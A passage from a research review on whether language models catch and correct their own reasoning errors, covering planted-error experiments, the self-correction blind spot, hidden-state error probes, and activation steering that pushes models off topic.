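| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

QwQ and R1 are reasoning models, trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. The planted errors did little harm to R1's performance, while the smallest models rarely recovered from them. For most models, the source of the opening made little difference. QwQ was the exception, and the study suggests that its tendency to check its own work depends on the style of the text it is continuing.

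von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open reasoning models on problems that all of them could solve. They edited the models' reasoning in seven ways, such as adding a false mathematical fact or replacing a step with a paragraph from Wikipedia. In most cases the models still reached the right answer in at least five of eight attempts.

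Models also continued each other's edited reasoning, which tests more directly whether a model's own states help. By the same standard, QwQ-32B solved 99.3% of problems when it continued its own reasoning, and 97.1% and 98.4% when it continued that of two smaller models. The smallest model solved 65.3% from its own reasoning and about 67% from the others'. If recovery depended on states specific to the model that wrote the reasoning, swapping models should have lowered the solve rates more. The rates depended instead on how capable the continuing model was.

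### The same error in the user's message

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) kept the error the same and changed only where it appeared. In one condition, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and the model's turn begins with "The answer is 3." In the other, that sentence is part of the user's message. One model ended its turn without comment in the first condition but explained in the second that the answer is 2.

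Tsui measures the difference with a "blind spot":

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

The blind spot is the relative drop in a model's recovery rate when an error appears in its own turn instead of the user's message. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own turn has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training, on problems ranging from simple sums to competition mathematics, while reasoning models had little or none.

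Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. DeepSeek-V3's success rate on errors in its own turn rose from 57% to 90%, close to the 91% of DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1. So the models could correct most of these errors but usually didn't attempt to unless prompted. Tsui attributes this to training data. In the usual collections of example answers, the typical one contains no words such as "wait" or "however", while in two large collections generated by reasoning models, the typical answer contains 30 to 170 such words. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces removed 76% of its blind spot.

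The benchmark makes "Wait" look better than it would be in ordinary use, because every item contains an error and needless doubt costs nothing.

Tsui also found that the models' internal states at the last token of the error differed in a consistent direction between the two conditions. Shifting the states towards the user-message condition made two small models correct more errors in their own turn, even though the text was unchanged. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the states in this direction, so it must work in some other way.

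An internal representation of whose turn it is therefore affects whether a model corrects an error. But the model can get this from the marker at the start of the turn, without any information about its earlier processing. The two conditions also differ in more than authorship, because an error in the user's message comes with a new turn in which the model is expected to respond, while an error in the model's own turn may look like a finished answer. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate authorship from this difference and makes no claim about authorship itself.

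*Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of authorship. It kept the proposed answer in the prompt and changed only the statement of who had written it. Models rated answers attributed to themselves about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale, but they corrected every wrong answer whether the prompt attributed it to them or to another assistant. Because scores were perfect in both conditions, the test could not have detected a small difference in correction. Still, the result suggests that the blind spot depends more on the model's position in the conversation than on its belief about who made the error.

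### Asking for a second look

Before reasoning models, researchers usually tested self-correction by asking a model to review a finished answer. Early studies reported gains, but Huang and colleagues argued in 2023 that some of them came from using outside feedback to decide when to stop revising.

Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024), in *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, removed this help. They had ChatGPT write four answers to a question, criticise each one and then give a final answer. This improved its answers on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. On HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.2%. Accuracy was 80.8% when ChatGPT saw its four answers without the criticism, so the criticism caused the drop. Review helped mainly when most of the initial answers were wrong.

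The results are still mixed. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) finds that the benefit of self-correction depends on the task. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested 29 open models, including some reasoning models, on up to three tasks each. Always accepting the revised answer lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 model-task combinations.

Zhang's analysis shows why a good model can lose from a second look. If A is the share of answers that were right at first, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and H the share of right answers that it spoils, accuracy changes by

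$$\Delta = (1 - A)\,R - A\,H$$

A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model got 79.5% of GSM8K problems right at first. Revising its answers corrected 48.1% of the wrong ones and made 4.2% of the right ones wrong, for a net gain of 6.5 percentage points. At the same rates, a model that started at 95% would lose about 1.6 points. For revision to help, a model with more accurate first answers has to tell its right answers from its wrong ones more reliably.

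Reasoning models have made more progress at correcting themselves while they work, as R1 did after the planted errors. They are also better at locating mistakes. Von Recum and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 44%, QwQ-32B 90% and OpenAI's o3 91% on a test of finding the first wrong step in written arithmetic. Reasoning training may not explain the whole difference, since a newer Qwen model without it scored 76%. The test is also a reading task, because the model looks for mistakes in someone else's working.

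### Right answers after faulty reasoning

A model can also recover without writing a correction. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, had GPT-5 write faulty reasoning for each problem and placed it at the start of a reasoning model's trace. In one case the planted error was 3 + 4 = 6. The model carried this error through its reasoning and concluded that the answer was $20, but then gave the user the correct answer, $18.

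Three models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output usually recovered from planted errors without correcting them in their reasoning. On GSM8K problems, they gave the right answer after reasoning that ended on a wrong one in 55% to 78% of cases, and corrected the error within the reasoning in less than 6%. On a harder set of competition problems, these hidden recoveries made up 41% to 59% of cases. The small Qwen3-4B corrected far more errors in its reasoning, including 43% of those in GSM8K problems and 82% of those in the harder set.

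Phan and colleagues infer that the models detect the error internally. To check whether the models had memorised the answers, they used newly written problems, and the models still recovered. They also hid the question, in case the models were ignoring the reasoning and solving the problem again, and some recoveries remained. But the visible reasoning may contain what the model needs to correct the error. The line "3 + 4 = 6" shows the 3 and the 4, and a model that adds them again gets 7. Re-reading could therefore produce the recovery, even though the model doesn't write the correction down.

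To find an internal signal, the researchers compared the models' states while writing right answers after faulty reasoning with their states while writing right answers after sound reasoning. They called the average difference the critique vector. At one layer, the words it most strongly promotes include "Wait" and "however" in one model and "wrongly" and "Nope" in another. Adding the vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the GSM8K problems with planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. Adding it also made the models better at finding errors in solutions they had not written.

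This signal affects performance, at least when there is an error to find. The gains on ordinary problems were small and inconsistent. The improvement on other people's solutions suggests that the vector represents something like "there is a mistake in this text", which is a fact about the text rather than the model.

Jia and Mu (*From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, 2026) found that recovery from planted errors depends heavily on how hard the problem is. They planted errors in solutions that had led to correct answers, then sorted more than 21,000 continuations by Gemma 2 9B into three groups.

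| Test | Accuracy without planted errors | Ignored the error | Corrected it openly | Followed it to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (general and specialist knowledge) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The kind of error mattered much less than the difficulty of the problem. Changing a number misled Gemma in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K but in 64.5% on long arithmetic expressions. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern but followed more errors overall. A small model distilled from R1 followed far fewer, at most 16.8% on any of the three tests.

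The line between ignoring an error and correcting it is less certain. Another language model classified the recoveries, and changing its instructions raised the share classified as ignoring the error from 4% to 89%. Two people checked 500 cases and thought that, under the original instructions, the model had classified too many as open corrections. The share of errors that led to wrong answers did not depend on the instructions.

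One simple explanation for the effect of difficulty is that the model can work out the answer to an easy problem again from the question, so a wrong line in its reasoning does little harm. On a hard problem, it needs the written steps and has nothing to check them against. The model might instead have worked out the answer while reading the question and later reused that stored result from the cache. Neither study distinguishes between these two explanations.

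Jia and Mu also found that probes could predict from Gemma's internal states which of the three things it would do, but steering along a single probe direction changed nothing. Combining eight directions changed the outcome in 14 of the 57 cases where Gemma had followed the error. Phan and colleagues had more success with their vector, but they used reasoning models and built the vector from cases where the model recovered.

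### Why planted errors may be easier to catch

Planted errors may be easier for a model to detect internally than its own mistakes. Like other prefilled text, a planted error can conflict with the model's state just before it. In Eliza's problem, that state probably favoured "1.2" over the planted "1.5". A natural mistake usually produces no such conflict, because the model assigned the wrong token a fairly high probability. Even when the conflict is available, a model may not recognise where the word came from. In one trial in *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), software inserted "rowboat" into an answer by Qwen2.5-72B, and the model apologised for the word as its own mistake.

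Models recover less often from their natural errors than from planted ones. Phan and colleagues found that when the reasoning in ordinary GSM8K traces ended on a wrong answer, the final answer was right in only about 5% to 11% of cases. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected and presented them in the user's message, where the models caught 4.3% to 10.8% of them. But natural errors cluster on problems that are hard for the model, while planted ones mostly fall on problems it can solve, so the low rates may reflect missing knowledge as much as a missing signal that something is wrong.

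Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, reduced this problem by using only questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Four non-reasoning models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solved mathematics problems and stated their confidence after each step. At the first wrong step, each model's average confidence was still between 95% and 99.9%. Confidence dropped by ten points or more at fewer than 9% of errors in Llama 3.1 8B and fewer than 2% in the other three models.

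Theron then changed the stated confidence at the wrong step. The models solved between 3.7 and 22.5 percentage points more of the problems when it was 10% than when it was 95%. Stating 10% after a correct step reduced the share solved by as much as 22.8 points. The models made use of stated doubt, but they did not express it themselves at the wrong steps. Their internal states may still have contained signs of the errors. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) found that probes can detect such signs even when stated confidence is high.

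### What makes a model write "Wait"

If access to internal states helps a reasoning model change course, it could do so during the forward pass that produces the word "Wait." Once the model has written the word, ordinary reading of its own output can explain what follows.

Confidence seems to be one of the causes. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) tested an idea close to Kumaran and colleagues' suggestion about backtracking. They took reasoning traces from three 32-billion-parameter models, found each sentence that proposed an answer, and added a line asking for the model's confidence from 0 to 9. They then computed the average difference between the model's states when it was more confident and when it was less confident.

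Next, they removed the question about confidence and used this difference to steer the model at the end of the proposal. Steering towards low confidence raised the probability that the next word would be "Wait", "But" or something similar by 36 to 42 percentage points. Steering towards high confidence lowered it by 22 to 34 points. They also steered with a second direction, the difference between final proposals and those followed by more reasoning. This direction changed backtracking about as much but had little effect on stated confidence. The confidence direction therefore captures more than the tendency to write "Wait".

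Without steering, stated confidence correlated only weakly (0.15) with whether the model stopped at that answer. The assessment could also be about the answer rather than the model, as with Gemma's trivia answers.

Most of this backtracking also achieved little. In 84% to 89% of traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but proposed it five to nine times on average. When Cheng and colleagues kept steering towards high confidence from the middle of a trace, the models wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens and lost little accuracy. *Oops, Wait* (2026) reports that a "wait" before the correct answer becomes probable tends to change the reasoning, while one afterwards usually only checks or repeats it.

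The trigger for backtracking can begin before the word that signals it. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, starting from Llama 3.1 8B. The direction that best produced backtracking came from the model's internal states 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, around the start of the previous sentence. A direction taken from Llama's states also made the reasoning model backtrack, but adding it to Llama had no such effect. Reasoning training had apparently connected an existing representation to a new behaviour, much as Shiller would expect.

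It is unclear what the direction represents. It does not directly promote the word "wait". It is often active when the model doesn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks without it, so Ward and colleagues think it is one of several causes. Adding random noise to the states also made "Wait" somewhat more common. That could mean anything unusual in the states makes the model more likely to check its work, but Ward and colleagues did not investigate this.

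In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) studied the same distilled model just before it wrote "wait". They identified the 50 features that most promoted the word and the 50 that most suppressed it. Steering with some of these features made the model start again, express uncertainty or finish. They tested four of the features on competition problems, and all four made the model's answers longer. The model solved 81% of the problems without steering, 79% to 84% with three of the features, and 61% with the fourth.

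The text can also trigger doubt. von Recum and colleagues found that models expressed more doubt just after an edit, sometimes writing "Wait" even when the inserted step was correct. Doubt returned to its normal level within about five sentences. In another test, a different model paraphrased the reasoning so far. This removed phrases such as "Hmm" and "let me see", and the reasoning model continued in the more assertive style. It expressed about half as much doubt as usual and got more answers wrong.

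If the internal trigger helps, a "Wait" that a model writes on its own should lead to more corrected solutions than one inserted at random or by another model that has only read the text. None of these studies made that comparison.

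## Error signals inside the model and whether they can be used

Yuan and colleagues used probes to find signals of errors inside models, even when the models stated high confidence. They tried four ways of using these signals to make models more accurate, but none helped much. They concluded that the signals can be used to detect errors but play no part in causing or fixing them. Other researchers have reduced computation or improved accuracy by having an outside program read similar signals.

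### A probe for wrong solutions

Yuan and colleagues had nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters solve math problems in numbered steps. Eight were ordinary models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, and one was a small reasoning model distilled from R1. For each model, they took one solution to each of 100 problems and trained a probe to predict, from the model's state at the solution's last token, whether the final answer was wrong.

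The probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong solution as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. On 200 new problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.95. When asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, the model rated right solutions 4.87 on average and wrong ones 4.55. These ratings had an AUROC of 0.67.

The 0.95 is the best result among the five models tested on new problems; the other four scored between 0.72 and 0.85. Even for Qwen2.5-3B, the probe scored only 0.80 in a smaller sample of 89 solutions. A probe trained on mathematics also did little better than guessing on common-sense questions (0.54 to 0.55), which is evidence against a general internal error signal.

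One of the wrong solutions is to a problem that asks how much milk a farmer collects in a week from 52 cows that each give 5 litres a day. The model worked out 260 litres a day, multiplied by 30 and rated its confidence 5 out of 5. The probe put the probability of an error at 93%. Yuan and colleagues describe this as a model that knows it is wrong but does not say so. The solution contains no words of doubt, but anyone who reads it can see that the model multiplied by 30 days instead of 7.

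### Whether the text reveals as much

Yuan and colleagues let the model finish its solution, ran it again over the finished text, and took the states for the probe from that second run. The same model can therefore recover the error signal by re-reading. It is less clear whether a different reader could recover it from the text as easily.

To find out, they trained a simple classifier on the words in the first step of each solution. It scored 0.59, while a probe reading the model's internal state at the end of that step scored 0.79. They interpret the gap as information that the model's text doesn't reveal. But a classifier that only weighs words can't check a calculation, so it is a poor substitute for a reader. They also didn't test any text classifier on complete solutions, where the probe scored 0.95.

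Better text classifiers come much closer to matching probes. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained probes on long reasoning traces from two Qwen3 models. The probes scored 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work and where the final answer appeared, scored 0.78 for one and 0.77 for the other. The researchers had decided in advance to count only a lead of at least 0.05 as evidence that a probe used information in the hidden states, and neither probe achieved that lead. Adding the probe's output to the text features did improve the predictions, so some further information was easy to extract from the hidden states.

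*Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that text classifiers came within a few points of a detector that reads internal signals, at least on the kinds of questions the classifiers were trained on. The gap was wider in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), where a probe scored 0.76 and a word-based classifier 0.64 before the model had stated an answer.

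### Hard problems or failed attempts

A probe can also score well without detecting anything about a particular attempt. Models fail more often on hard problems, so a probe that only recognises hard problems will usually rate wrong solutions as more suspect. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the score into two parts:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \lambda\, A_{\text{same}} + (1-\lambda)\, A_{\text{different}}$$

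Here A_same is the probe's score on pairs of one right and one wrong solution to the same problem, A_different is its score on such pairs from different problems, and λ is the share of pairs that come from the same problem. Yuan and colleagues' main test had only one solution per problem, so λ was zero and the overall score reflected only comparisons between problems.

Problem difficulty alone can produce very high scores in predicting correctness. Bulut predicted whether each of 192,000 solutions by R1 was right from the success of other attempts at the same problem. Most problems had only one other attempt. The predictions scored 0.87 without using the solution being judged.

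Bulut then recreated an experiment from *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), which had concluded that models track their own progress from the first few tokens of reasoning. The recreated probe scored 0.85 after four tokens, but only 0.50 when comparing solutions to the same problem. A probe built for such comparisons reached only 0.56, and most of its success came from three of the 22 problems. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) found a similar pattern for a measure based on token probabilities, which scored 0.80 on pairs from different questions and 0.58 on pairs from the same question.

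In one check of this kind, Yuan and colleagues generated five solutions to each of 50 problems and looked at the problems that a model had solved only some of the time. In three ordinary models, the probe's error score was 0.55 to 0.69 standard deviations higher for wrong solutions than for right ones. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the probe would pick out the wrong solution from a pair of one right and one wrong about 65% to 69% of the time. The difference was only 0.13 for Qwen2.5-14B and was reversed for the reasoning model, although only 14 problems were available for that model. So the states carry some information about the attempt itself, but much less than one would infer from the 0.95.

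To change course at the right moment, a model would also need to know where its solution went wrong. Subhnil and colleagues had the Qwen3 models continue from many points in their wrong solutions and looked for the step after which the models almost never reached the right answer. This step typically came about 70% to 75% of the way through. For the 4-billion-parameter model, no single probe located it better than a rule based only on the solution's length. The one probe tested on the 8-billion-parameter model did worse than the rule. The models' internal states may still contain the location, since the researchers estimated it from only a few continuations per step and their labels may be too noisy to reveal a good probe.

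### Four attempts to use the signal

Yuan and colleagues first used the probe to choose among several solutions to the same problem. The table shows the percentage of problems solved when they generated 12 solutions and picked one answer.

| How the answer was chosen | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 56 | 72 |
| Lowest error score from the probe | 62 | 70 |
| Most common answer | 75 | 75 |
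| Perfect choice | 88 | 91 |

The probe's training may explain this result. It saw one solution per problem, so it could learn to recognise hard problems, which doesn't help in choosing between solutions to the same problem. In *HSRM*, Li and Zhu (2026) instead trained a small network to rank right solutions above wrong ones within each problem, using 64 solutions per training problem. They tested it on four sizes of Qwen3 and four sets of mathematics problems, choosing from eight solutions each time. In 15 of the 16 combinations, it did at least as well as a text-only verifier with more than 25 times as many parameters. A text-only verifier with 7 billion parameters was still better on the harder problems. The small network probably benefits because a large model has already processed the text.

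Yuan and colleagues next asked the models to review their solutions and correct any errors. When every solution got a retry, accuracy fell from 60% to 57% in the smaller model and from 70% to 67% in the larger one. Using the probe to choose between the original and the revised solution left accuracy unchanged. When they used the true answers to trigger a retry only after a wrong first solution, accuracy rose by one percentage point in each model.

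The main obstacle was therefore the model's way of revising its work, not the probe. The smaller model got 40% of the problems wrong at first, so a gain of one point means it fixed only about one in 40 of its errors. Even a perfect error signal could not have achieved more with these retries, because knowing that an answer is wrong does not give the model a better way to revise it.

The third attempt was activation steering. The probe's weights define a direction in the model's internal states, and the researchers subtracted the part of each state that lay along it:

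$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

In this formula, h is the state and ŵ is the probe's direction, scaled to length one. Setting α to 1 removes the signal, and larger values reverse it. The smaller model gained at most three points. At the strongest setting, α = 8, it lost six points, while the larger model gained four. Even with 200 problems, changes of this size could be due to chance.

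The fourth attempt was patching, which copied internal states from a correct solution into a new run on problems that a model solved only some of the time. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 65% to 35% with copied states, and to zero with an equal mix of the copied states and the new run's own. The larger model's accuracy stayed at 33% with copied states and fell to 7% with the mix.

Yuan and colleagues also tried subtracting the error direction on these problems. This barely changed the smaller model's score but raised the larger model's from 33% to 47%, which does not fit their description of four failures. However, all the larger model's percentages are consistent with a sample of 15 problems, in which case the gain would be two problems.

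### What the failures establish

Yuan and colleagues compare the signal to a thermometer, which can show a fever but not cure it. Their results support the modest claim that steering along the probe's direction is not an easy way to improve reasoning. The experiments don't provide good enough evidence for the stronger claim that the signal is not causal.

Choosing among finished solutions and asking for a retry do not change the model's internal states, so neither can show what the error signal does inside the model. Patching does change those states, but it changes much more than the error signal. The state at a token also reflects the current word, its position and any results so far, and a correct solution may have reached a different stage by that point. Copying its state into a wrong solution could therefore disrupt the model whether or not the error signal matters. The half-and-half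 mixture lowered accuracy even more than a full replacement, which suggests that the states were incompatible. Copying states from another wrong solution would have been a useful control, to see whether accuracy fell as much.

Steering has a different problem, because if the signal prompts the model to check its work, subtracting it removes the reason to check. It would be more informative to strengthen the signal and see whether the model checks more often. Cheng and colleagues ran a test like this on reasoning models and found that steering towards low confidence made backtracking much more likely. Phan and colleagues' critique vector even improved accuracy on problems with planted errors. Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, steered ordinary models, which may never have learned to respond to such a signal by starting again.

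In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) also failed to correct errors by steering. They trained probes to detect wrong answers to trivia questions in seven models with up to 7 billion parameters, then steered each model along the probe's direction just before it answered. They tried six strengths, and none corrected any answers. They acknowledge that the direction might have no causal role or that they might have steered at the wrong place or strength. Trivia is also an unpromising test, because a general direction for "wrong answer" doesn't contain the correct name or date.

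More precise interventions can reveal an effect. Kumaran and colleagues found that restoring Gemma's state at the line break after an answer affected its verdict. A probe could also predict the verdict from the token after the line break and from another token further on, but restoring the states there recovered nothing, so Gemma apparently did not use the information at those two tokens.

### Programs that act on the signal

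A designer can benefit from information in a model's internal states even if the model doesn't use it. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a probe to decide when a model should stop reasoning. Each time an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model reached a possible answer, the probe estimated the probability that it was right, and the software ended the reasoning once that probability passed a threshold. With the threshold at 0.9, the model wrote 19% fewer tokens and its accuracy stayed at 88.6%. At 0.85, it wrote 24% fewer and its accuracy was 88.2%. Stopping after a fixed number of possible answers gave an accuracy of 82.5%, compared with 87.4% for the probe at about the same number of tokens.

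Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether they are right but don't use this information. The token savings show that the model often kept reasoning when it had little to gain. But this model was trained to imitate R1's long reasoning, so it may keep checking because of that training, even if the same signal affects its other decisions. A program could also save tokens by detecting easy problems, where the first answer is usually right.

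The trade-off is sometimes less favourable. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), using a probe to stop reasoning early saved 39% of the tokens but kept only 89% of the full accuracy. On a set of logic puzzles, it saved only 6% of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%. It still did better than stopping at a fixed point.

Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Speedup*, used the KV cache to decide whether a problem needed long reasoning. A small network estimated the problem's difficulty from the cached keys and values. One version of the software chose short or long reasoning at the start, and the other could switch between them while the model was writing. The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B.

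| Method | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always short | 56.8% | 616 | 90.4% | 211 |
| Always long | 61.0% | 4,150 | 93.3% | 1,632 |
| Choice at the start | 60.4% | 3,963 | 91.4% | 554 |
| Switching while writing | 57.8% | 727 | 89.2% | 273 |

Xing and colleagues emphasise that switching on MATH-500 used less than a fifth of the tokens of long reasoning and scored 3.2 points lower. But always using short reasoning took even fewer tokens and scored only one point below switching. On GSM8K, switching was less accurate than short reasoning and used more tokens. A fairer comparison is with a program that picks long reasoning at random for some share of the problems. It would need an average of about 3,650 tokens per problem to reach 60.4% on MATH-500, fewer than the program that read the cache used. It would need about 1,460 to reach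 57.8%, twice as many as switching used. The cache therefore helped in some settings but not others, and chance may explain some of the small differences in accuracy.

Filtering solutions before a vote has brought larger gains in accuracy. In *CLUE*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded how a model's internal states changed between the start and the end of its reasoning, and averaged these changes separately over 10,000 right and 10,000 wrong solutions. The model then wrote 64 solutions to each new problem, and only the 16 closest to the average for right solutions counted in the vote. On AIME 2024, a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 21 of 30 problems correctly (70.0%), up from 17 (56.7%) when all 64 solutions counted. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) discarded the less confident half of 128 solutions and weighted the remaining votes by confidence.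 This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME 2024 by 7.9 points over an ordinary vote.

Liang and colleagues also compared their program with GPT-4o, which judged the solutions from the text alone. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the program classified 80.9% of solutions correctly, compared with 47.5% for GPT-4o when it read the full reasoning and 58.6% when it read only the final response. For a 4-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o classified 80.1% correctly from the final response, close to the program's 81.1% from the states. GPT-4o is weak at mathematics by current standards, so a newer model might match or beat the program in both cases.

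### Information that the model may not be able to reach

An outside program can read states that the model cannot. Zhang and colleagues' probe read the output of the last layer, which later tokens cannot attend to. Xing and colleagues' network read the KV cache, which the model also uses. The difference may not matter much in most cases, because Li and Zhu found that the layers just below the last were often as informative.

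To train each of these probes, its designer also had at least a hundred solutions, and sometimes thousands, already marked as right or wrong. The model has no such labels while it works, so it can act on the same pattern only if training has taught it how. Yuan and colleagues suggest training models to respond to their own error signals, but did not test this.

Running the model again over the finished text reproduces its internal states, so a program that reads them during the first run gains speed but no new information. The speed can still be very useful. Li and Zhu's network can rank eight solutions with very little extra computation, whereas a separate verifier that reads the text must process all eight from the beginning.

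## Returning to the topic under activation steering

Yuan and colleagues steered models to try to improve their answers, whereas McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models to spoil their answers and see whether they would recover. They pushed each model's internal states towards a topic unrelated to the question throughout the answer. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model they tested, sometimes broke off, wrote that it had made a mistake and went back to the question. They call this endogenous steering resistance because nothing outside the model prompts the recovery.

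If the model returns to the topic in response to the steering itself, this would be a case of self-monitoring that improves an answer. But steering also makes the model write irrelevant text, and the model may return to the topic only because it reads that text.

### Pushing an answer off topic

The 38 questions were about everyday tasks, such as how to add fractions, fold a fitted sheet or write a business plan. The researchers drew the distracting topics from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal state down into many separate features. They left out abstract features and any that were already active when the model answered the question normally. While the model wrote, they steered it along the chosen feature's direction at one layer, at every token. Because weak steering changes little and strong steering produces gibberish, they searched for the strength at which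 first attempts averaged about 30 points out of 100 for each feature, compared with about 90 without steering.

Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers. It counted a new attempt only when the answer explicitly started over, with words such as "Let me try again", and scored each attempt on how well it answered the question and avoided the distracting topic. Four other models regraded a sample of 1,000 answers, and the graders agreed at least 90% of the time on whether an answer contained a new attempt.

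In one trial, Llama was asked how to calculate probability while being steered with a feature for lists of body positions. Its answer, which McKenzie and colleagues reproduce on their web page, began by explaining that the method depends on "the position of the body" and told the reader to lean forward with arms crossed and count each "zap" they felt. After a similar passage about sitting, Llama wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", said that these methods were not real, and explained probability properly. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. The second attempt still mentioned Snell's law, a rule about how light bends, which the researchers attributed to the continued steering.

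Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 trials, and the restart led to a better score in 3.8% of all trials (about 185 answers). The other four models, Llama 3.1 8B and three Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, restarted in at most 1.2% of trials and improved in less than 1%. No model restarted in 7,892 trials without steering. The behaviour doesn't depend on the autoencoder, since steering Llama 3.3 70B with directions taken from random Wikipedia articles gave a similar success rate (3.6%) in a smaller test.

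Size may not be the reason for the gap between models, which also differ in training, architecture and the layer at which they were pushed. The researchers steered the 70-billion-parameter model at layer 33 of 80, after finding that this gave clearer results than layer 50, for which the autoencoder was built. That left 47 layers above the push, compared with 13 in Llama 3.1 8B and 24 in the largest Gemma. Only the layers above a push can respond to it at the same token, so the largest model had many more layers in which to recover.

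The rates also leave out cases where a model returns to the question without saying so. The researchers built a second grader to find these cases, but it gave high scores to many answers that a person thought had not recovered, so they did not use its scores.

### The off-topic text is enough

In the most informative control, the researchers took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers from the steered Llama, placed them at the start of an unsteered Llama's answer, and let it continue. This is the same technique as planting an error in a model's reasoning, except that they inserted a whole passage instead of a wrong number.

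| Condition | Trials | Restarted | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, 500 characters of off-topic text | 200 | 7.0% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, 1,100 characters | 192 | 13.5% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, 1,500 characters | 177 | 11.3% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, 2,000 characters | 109 | 11.9% | about 95% |
| Steered throughout, same questions | not reported | 2–3% | about 50% |

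The unsteered model had no altered activations to detect, only the text. It still restarted several times as often as the steered model, and its restarts nearly always worked. The visible text is therefore enough to prompt a restart, and steering seems to hinder it.

The figures for the steered model are rough because the researchers kept only overall totals. The figures are lower than the 7.4% in the main experiment at least partly because the researchers needed long off-topic passages, so they excluded questions where the model had corrected itself early.

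The control also changes two things at once. The unsteered model has different internal states for the off-topic passage, and it isn't being steered as it continues. The absence of steering alone could explain why its second attempts go so well. To test whether the steered model's states contribute anything, researchers could have the steered model write the off-topic passage, switch the steering off, and then either keep the KV cache or rebuild it from the text. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used a similar design to test whether models can report a steered concept. If the model restarted more often with the original cache, the stored states would have to contain some useful trace of the steering. McKenzie and colleagues' controls don't include this comparison.

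The unsteered model may even have had a signal that the steered one lacked. It assigns a very low probability to a sentence about zaps in an answer about probability, whereas steering makes such sentences likely. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that Llama 3.1 70B is less certain of what comes next when it reads another model's answer than when it reads its own. They traced part of the effect to an internal representation of how unlikely the latest token was. The effect was absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion, which might help explain why larger models restart more readily. However, they didn't study restarts, and a fresh copy of the model would compute the same signal from the same text. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can resist the direction of an inserted passage, and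 that their ability to recognise such passages may rest partly on superficial cues such as style and formatting.

### Staying on topic afterwards

Reading its own text can prompt the model to start again, but the steering is still active during the second attempt. Models tend to continue with text similar to what they have just written, so a few sentences about probability might be enough to keep the next ones on probability. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by comparing 447 natural corrections with answers that the steered model continued from an on-topic opening of the same length.

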